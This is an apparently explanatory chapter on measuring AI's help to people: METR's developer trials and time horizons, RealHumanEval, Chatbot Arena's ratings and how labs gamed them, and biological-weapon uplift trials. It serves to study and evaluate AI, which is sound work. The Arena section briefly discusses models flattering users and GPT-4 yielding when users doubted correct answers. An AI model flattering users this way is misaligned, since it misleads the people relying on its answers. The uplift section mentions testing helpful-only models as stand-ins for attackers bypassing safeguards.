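The non-profit METR has tested both people working with AI and AI working alone. In 2025 it timed experienced software developers with and without AI tools and found that the tools slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Its other measure, the time horizon, rates a model by how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete alone. This measure doesn't depend on developers agreeing to work without AI, and METR has published it for one new model after another.

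### Sixteen developers and their own work

In ChatBench and the Oxford medical trial, researchers chose the questions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, let the participants bring their own work. The 16 developers all contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On average they had five years' experience of their project. METR paid them $150 an hour, and each piece of work went through these steps:

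1. The developer lists issues to work on, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and splits up any that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecasts how long each issue would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI on that issue. If so, they can use any AI tool, or none. If not, they can still use a search engine.
4. The developer does the work, usually while recording their screen, and submits it to the project. Another developer typically reviews it and may ask for changes.
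5. The developer reports the total time, including any changes after the review.

In one issue, a tool that splits text into sentences treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the issue to the no-AI group, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Because the developers defined the issues before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces once they had AI. Becker and colleagues calculated:

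change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 246 issues, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

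The raw average completion times differed by 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the issues assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, according to the developers' forecasts. Because the trial had few developers and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero, it is better evidence against the 20% time saving the developers believed in than for a slowdown of any particular size.

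### Why the work may have felt faster

The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longest, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each issue only once, with AI either allowed or not allowed, so they never saw how long the same issue would have taken under the other condition.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking the AI's output, waiting for it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work seem quicker than it was.

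Developers in the trial could choose whether to use AI on the issues where it was allowed, so a developer who knew exactly when it would help should have lost little or no time. In the labelled recordings, developers used it on about 84% of those issues. The slowdown therefore partly reflects how well they judged when to use AI, which a test of the model alone would not measure.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The developers already knew the projects well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. AI might save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now obsolete. The trial also didn't score AI working alone on the same issues, so it can't measure synergy.

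### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In these results, a negative number means AI saved time.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
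|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates had moved towards a speedup, but both new intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason.

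In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer submits only the first six, because they don't mind doing those without AI, the trial would show no saving.

Some developers also abandoned tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of these tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, working without AI would look faster than it was. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the developers it lost.

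METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the real speedup. That is plausible, but it assumes that AI helps most on the tasks developers held back. In the first trial, the same kind of expectation was wrong by about 40 percentage points. METR also bases its view that developers had become faster by early 2026 partly on conversations with participants, though it acknowledges that such reports can be unreliable.

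Other researchers have similar trouble keeping a control group away from AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and describe control groups' easy access to AI as a problem particular to trials of language models. In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug outside the trial.

### Comparing two models instead

METR listed several alternatives, including shorter trials with better pay, surveys, and records of how developers use AI in ordinary work. It also considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind, but it might drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

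Another option was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design in which everyone used AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further). METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

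No participant has to give up AI in this design, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the 1.8 figure compares one person-AI pair with another, so it doesn't measure uplift over a person working alone. It also comes from a single task, on which better models might help much more or much less than usual.

METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with access to internal information from Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

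### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure while the developer trial was under way. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks alone, and software scores the results.

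METR fits an S-shaped curve like the one in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of ChatBench, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which the probability of success is 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve, which gives the model about a 60% chance on a task that takes a person 2 hours 25 minutes and about 40% on one that takes 9 hours 40 minutes.

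METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models, including these:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

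The five hours in a five-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every five-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that the people METR timed had little background knowledge of them, like a new employee or a freelancer.

This helps explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a horizon of an hour while AI tools built on it slowed developers down. The issues in the trial took about two hours on average, and the curve predicts that the model will fail more often than it succeeds on tasks of that length. The developers also knew their projects well. A newcomer would have needed longer, so the same issues would rank as harder on METR's scale. The solutions also had to satisfy human reviewers, and METR has found that models do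 much worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a test.

### How the number spread

According to its log, METR regularly added models, publishing figures for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, GPT-5 in August, Claude Opus 4.5 in December, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, for which OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model.

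An Anthropic research post quoted by Ftrain cites METR's figure for Opus 4.5 and calls METR's measure one of the most widely cited capability assessments. The post contrasts it with data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where even the 99.9th percentile of Claude's uninterrupted turns lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two can't be compared directly, because METR tests a model with no human interaction, whereas Claude Code users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions.

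By late 2026, labs were publishing their own time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, both based on work inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the METR figures for these models are projections, not direct measurements, but the gap is very large.

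Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says the tech world seems to follow each update to METR's graph closely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the measure and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal." Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes the figures alongside other benchmarks.

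The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

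### Why METR could keep repeating one of them

METR could produce a new time-horizon figure each time a lab released a model, which helped make the measure a recurring number. Press attention alone doesn't explain this, since Fortune and other outlets covered the developer trial too. An evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, which would ideally finish in a day but in practice take one to two weeks. METR reuses the human times, so it doesn't need new participants. It can also test older models, as it did in January 2026 when it ran a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the enlarged set of tasks. METR can't repeat the developer trial under its original conditions, because developers no longer work as they did in early 2025.

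The time horizons are also all on one scale, so anyone can add a new model to the chart. The trial's result is a percentage relative to developers working without AI, and that comparison changes as their habits and projects change.

Cost was probably a smaller obstacle. The 143 hours of labelled recordings were 29% of the total, so the developers worked about 490 hours. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $74,000, which is a lot for a non-profit to spend on every new model but very little for a frontier lab. Paying more might bring back some reluctant developers, but a lab would still have to find people willing to do their real work without AI.

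The time horizon also relies on people, and this is becoming a problem too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best models at about a human working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR has to pay for a week of work to time one person on a task that long.

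The update also included tasks that software can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

### RealHumanEval, a coding test built for reuse

A year before METR's trial, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, built a website to make tests with programmers easy to repeat. It had a code editor, a set of tasks and an AI assistant that other researchers could swap for a newer one. The team hoped it would "become a standard for evaluation". The name refers to HumanEval, a static benchmark of short programming problems.

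The study's 243 participants, mostly computer science students, received a $15 gift card each. Each had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as possible, either without AI or with one of seven models from the GPT and Code Llama families. Some models suggested code as the person typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The models received the task only if the participant typed it in.

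People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, the only statistically significant reduction. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short.

Higher benchmark scores didn't bring equal gains for users. The larger Code Llama chat model scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller one, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only about 8% faster, with an interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. AI seemed to help most with reorganising data, where it cut the time by 26%. On algorithm problems taken from HumanEval, people with AI took 11% longer.

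People's preferences were also a poor guide to how fast they worked with a model. They accepted 5% of the larger Code Llama's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's, but they worked faster with the larger model.

Mozannar and colleagues reran the test when GPT-4o came out. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes the study as having 213 participants and no GPT-4o, so the addition presumably took about 30 people and $450 in gift cards. Because these people joined later, the researchers could not randomly assign them alongside the others, and a difference between GPT-4o's users and the rest could come from the people instead of the model. To avoid this, anyone adding a model would need to recruit a new comparison group at the same time.

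The survey presents RealHumanEval as an evaluation method but doesn't apply it to any new model. No frontier lab appears to have reported a RealHumanEval result, although the code and data are public.

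## Chatbot Arena: human votes that labs did adopt

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it has since become a company called Arena. Frontier labs have often cited Arena's rankings when launching models, but they don't seem to have reported results from HALIE, CheckMate or RealHumanEval. The rankings show which answers people prefer, not how much a model helps them.

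### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any request, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before picking a winner, calling it a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses the votes to study people's rising standards, notes that hiding the names stops voters from judging a model by its reputation.

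A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the chance that a voter prefers one model to the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

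This is the same curve as in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis of ChatBench, with an opponent in place of a question. Software finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models' ratings can be compared even if the models were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the same range as chess ratings. The usual chess formula is:

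chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

In September 2026, Arena listed a text rating of 1506 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1382 for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba. Under the base-10 formula used in chess, this 124-point gap means Fable 5's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.31), or 67%. Arena's explanation of the scaling doesn't include that formula, and using e instead of 10 would lower the figure to 58%. Either way, voters would often prefer the small model, although Fable 5's listed price was 250 times as high. GLM-5.3-Flash, another cheap model, was rated 1475, so by the chess formula Fable 5 would beat it only 54% of the time.

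Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change nothing, so a high rating can't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. Many ratings are also too close to separate, so Arena gives each model a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks it could hold given the uncertainty in the ratings.

### What a vote measures

A vote records a preference between two sets of replies, usually after a very short exchange. Conversations in the data up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns. Nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct or whether the visitor achieved anything with it. For example, someone who asks how to fix a leaking tap votes before trying the repair. Some visitors don't need an answer and just want to see what the models can do.

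Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of experts, so the votes are not just noise. But the experts read the same two answers and, like the public, don't find out whether the advice worked, for example whether it stopped a tap from leaking.

Some newer votes probably come from people in the middle of real work. Since March 2026, the site has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these comparisons involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena estimates the effects of these two new biases and removes them from the ratings.

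In June 2026 the company added Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by what users do, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. A download shows more reliably than a vote that the user wanted the result, though the file may still be useless. Such signals can also mislead. Until the end of September, Arena's "steerability" score rewarded models for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, but gave no credit to a model that got things right the first time.

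### From student project to launch announcements

Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reports that the total had passed 82 million by June 2026, with more than 10 million visitors a month. He founded the company in April 2025 with Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, also from Berkeley. It was called LMArena until January 2026.

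SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) also mentions an earlier $100 million seed round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures put in another $200 million in October 2026 at a $3.1 billion valuation.

Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its revenue at $100 million a year in June, although customers pay by usage, so the income may not recur. Arena has a conflict of interest because some of the labs it ranks are its customers, though this doesn't prove that the rankings favour them.

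Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model regained the lead the next day. On March 4, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top. Later that year, Google tested an image model on the site under the codename "Nano Banana" before releasing it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The codename was still in use in October 2026, when Arena's changelog listed a "gemini-nano-banana-2.1".

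The Next Web reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cited Arena rankings in their launch announcements. Arena still ranks the leading labs' new models. In September and October, it added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Wonder. It is less clear whether the labs still use the results in their publicity.

### Private testing and Llama 4

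In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick jumped to second place, which confused users because they found it no better than lower-ranked models. A likely reason, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users could get.

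Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in March, before the Llama 4 release. The total was 43 when Arena's image-understanding leaderboard was included. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

A lab that privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result can raise its score through luck alone, because every rating depends partly on who happened to vote. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. If a lab submitted 27 identical copies with that margin, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

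Arena replied that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a lab can exploit that margin. A better reply is that ratings keep changing as new people vote, so an advantage gained by luck shrinks. Arena calculated that this advantage would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would fall to zero as votes accumulate.

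Arena also objected that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. Their paper reports the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's lower estimate of the effect of luck is more believable.

New votes don't remove the other advantage, which is finding out what voters like. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Arena considers this kind of selection good because it helps labs find their best model. But the version voters like best may not be the most useful one, as users suspected with Maverick.

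Arena says it ranks only the model a lab finally releases, according to The Decoder. Maverick seems to have been an exception. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the problem of labs publishing only their highest score.

Arena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in early 2025 and believe only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised to state the rule more clearly. It also said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if the lab had tested more than ten versions at once.

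### Learning the test

Labs also receive the prompts that people send to their models on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. These prompts help a lab prepare for later votes, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. With none, the model beat a small Llama model 23.5% of the time on 500 difficult Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9% of the time. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so it had improved on Arena's prompts but not in general.

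Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the answers, so the experiment can't show how much a rating from human votes would rise. Singh and colleagues had already noted that rankings on these 500 prompts closely match the site's real ones, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

The mix of requests has changed too. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons. Their ratings therefore came from an older mix of requests and are less reliable for judging them against newer models. Arena said it would clearly mark the models it had retired.

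### Style and flattery

People may vote for an answer because it is longer or better laid out. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model can take extra features into account, which the site uses for "style control". In its simplest form, this adds one term to the formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in strength + style effect × difference in style))

Length is one example of a style feature. If longer answers tend to win even when the two models are otherwise equally strong, the calculation attributes some of those wins to length, which lowers the ratings of models that write long answers. This can overcorrect, because some long answers win by including useful details.

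Flattery is harder to correct for. Software can count words and headings, but it can't easily distinguish deserved praise from empty praise. A voter who asks about a business plan may prefer an answer that calls it brilliant to one that points out a flaw, and hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this. In the CheckMate study, Wenda Li suspected that training on human feedback had taught GPT-4 to give in when users doubted its answers. Arena's votes are also human feedback, so a lab that trains on them could strengthen the same tendency. It is unclear how much flattery affects the current ratings.

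### Ratings that follow expectations

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's opinions of a model reflect what they achieve with it. Each of the 162 participants first saw a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a better or worse one from the same family. They then used the model, which was one of six GPT or Claude models, to recreate an image, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms.

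People who expected a better model gave it higher ratings before they started using it. The gap in ratings narrowed with use but didn't close. The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, but more capable models led to better work.

The researchers then looked at what predicted changes in people's ratings from start to end. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

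| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in the user's confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically significant, but noisy grading could have hidden a real link between quality and ratings. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better. The other two predictors came from the participants' own opinions, so their match with the participants' ratings is less surprising.

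Morabito and colleagues argue that preference data like Arena's partly measures whether models meet expectations. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because participants saw a model's name and a description of its abilities, while Arena hides names until after the vote. They recommend hiding names as one remedy, but this fails if voters can recognise a model from its writing. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and in-app ratings, where people know which product they are using.

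Even when model names are hidden, people can misjudge how much a model has helped them, as some of HALIE's crossword players did. Arena can't detect these mistakes from votes because it doesn't separately record whether the person succeeded.

### What made adoption easy

Arena's visitors come because they want to use a chatbot, and they supply both the tasks and the labour for free. In return they can use leading models at no charge, which Chiang and colleagues expected would encourage people to take part. By contrast, Dynabench's researchers had to pay people to write questions, and many of the developers METR approached didn't want to work without AI.

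The results are also easy to publish. A lab can report one number or a rank, and readers can compare it with those of every other model on the leaderboard. Scores have no maximum, so they can keep rising, unlike scores on a test where all models approach 100%. Arena has since added leaderboards for coding, images, search and other uses, so labs can compete for first place in more categories.

Arena can add new models quickly because it needs only enough votes comparing each one with some of the models already there. In 2025, it was announcing scores for models it had tested before release once they had 2,000 votes. Claude Fable 5.1 was on the text leaderboard on September 2, 2026, one day after the date on its system card. The RealHumanEval team had to recruit more programmers to add GPT-4o.

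Arena also lets developers see how the public reacts to an unfinished model before launch, and had run more than 300 of these pre-release tests by April 2025. Measuring uplift on the site would be much harder, because some visitors would have to do their tasks without a chatbot.

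## Uplift trials: testing whether a model helps people do dangerous things

Frontier labs do compare people with and without a model in one area, the risk that someone will use it to cause serious harm. In these uplift trials, participants attempt a safe stand-in for part of a dangerous project. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have run such trials, mostly on biological risks. Most have been small, and the results have been only part of the evidence in decisions about releasing a model.

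### Why the risk depends on people

Labs define dangerous capabilities partly by what a model enables people to do. Anthropic puts a model in its CB-1 category if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons. Its CB-2 category is for models that could help expert-backed teams produce new weapons with effects far worse than those of COVID-19. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) quotes a similar OpenAI commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they couldn't otherwise get.

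A high score on a virology benchmark doesn't show that a novice could get useful answers from the model, or would have the manual skill to follow them. Red-teaming does involve people, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it usually stops once the model produces something harmful, before anyone checks whether a person could use that output or could have found the same information with a search engine. If a model repeats a dangerous passage from a library book, the text is harmful, but it gives no uplift to someone who could have borrowed the book.

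### How a trial is built

A typical trial has five parts:

- **Participants:** Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they choose people with a similar level of skill, such as students or biologists with doctorates.
- **Control group:** These people have the internet but no AI.
- **Task:** Participants write a plan or a protocol, or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills.
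- **Grading:** Experts mark the work against a rubric, ideally without knowing who had AI.
- **Threshold:** The lab decides what result would be worrying.

Labs often give participants a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The trial then estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards.

Labs also tend to report uplift as a ratio, U = P / H, where P is the score with the model and H is the score without it, instead of as the difference P − H. U is 2.5 whether the model raises scores from 20% to 50% or from 2% to 5%, but the difference is 30 points in the first case and 3 points in the second. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone with AI does, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, that warning can depend on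 one person. If three of ten people succeed with AI and none of ten succeed without it, a single success in the control group would bring U down from infinity to 3.

### From OpenAI's 2024 study to Claude Opus 4.5

In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 100 people did research tasks related to creating a biological threat. A review of public trials by Vaccaro and colleagues lists 25 people per group and puts the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it at 1.15, which was not statistically significant. In a RAND study from the same period, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the ratio was 0.94, so teams with AI did slightly worse. Meta found no significant uplift for Llama 3 in trials on chemical and biological attacks or in a cybersecurity exercise with 62 of its own staff.

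Anthropic's trials in 2025 were the first in the review to find significant uplift:

| System card | Task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | 2.1 (significant) |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Opus 4: 2.5 (significant); Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virology task | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |

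Zhang, Knight and colleagues write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3.

The ratios vary too much between trials to be used for ranking models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in its own system card and 1.5 in the next, although participants in both trials had to draft the same kind of plan. That difference of 0.6 is larger than the 0.4 between its original score and Opus 4's 2.5. Different participants, different graders or chance could explain it, and the review lists no sample size for any of the three cards.

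### Two trials of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives much more detail. In the first of two trials, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours over three days to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. The 96-point rubric included 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

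Six people had only the internet, and the others had Mythos Preview or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task alone, as an agent with extra tools.

| Who wrote the protocol | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
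| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

People using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the internet-only group but were still far from the threshold. Unusually for a lab, Anthropic tested people alone, the model alone and the two together on the same task. The model alone did about as well as the biologists using it, so there was no sign of synergy. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than people using its predecessor, possibly because they had one less day or because the groups were so small.

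In the second trial, ten biologists with similar backgrounds used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered the results notable if graders had judged at least one plan both credible and substantially improved by the model, and if the results had differed clearly from those for earlier models. No plan met this standard. Graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Anthropic describes no control group, so the findings depended on experts' judgement of how much the model had helped.

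Anthropic used the trials, along with expert red-teaming and automated tests, to conclude that Mythos Preview was below CB-2. Anthropic was less sure about CB-1 and applied the CB-1 protections anyway, so a different result in the protocol trial might have changed little.

Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because of the model's hacking ability, not because of either trial, and it states that its scaling policy did not require the decision. The cyber tests named in the card, such as Cybench and CyberGym, score the model without a human partner. Anthropic's strictest limit on a release up to that point was therefore based mainly on what the model could do by itself.

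### What Anthropic ran for later models

Anthropic ran new trials for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, but did not list the virology protocol trial among its evaluations. Seven chemists who worked with the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet. Five three-person teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, repeated the scenario exercise, and all their plans had critical gaps.

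Anthropic got its strongest evidence about CB-2 from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, designed ways to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the non-specialist teams outscored all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, compared with 16 hours with it, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate.

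Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than before. It released Fable 5 to the public with new filters on advanced biology research, and planned to offer the unfiltered biology capabilities only to vetted users.

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has less evidence on uplift. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, and the card's human-run tests had no internet-only group. Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, but the developers in METR's first trial were also confident that AI had helped them when it had slowed them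 down.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, encouraged Anthropic to run more evaluations with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

### Large gains on screen

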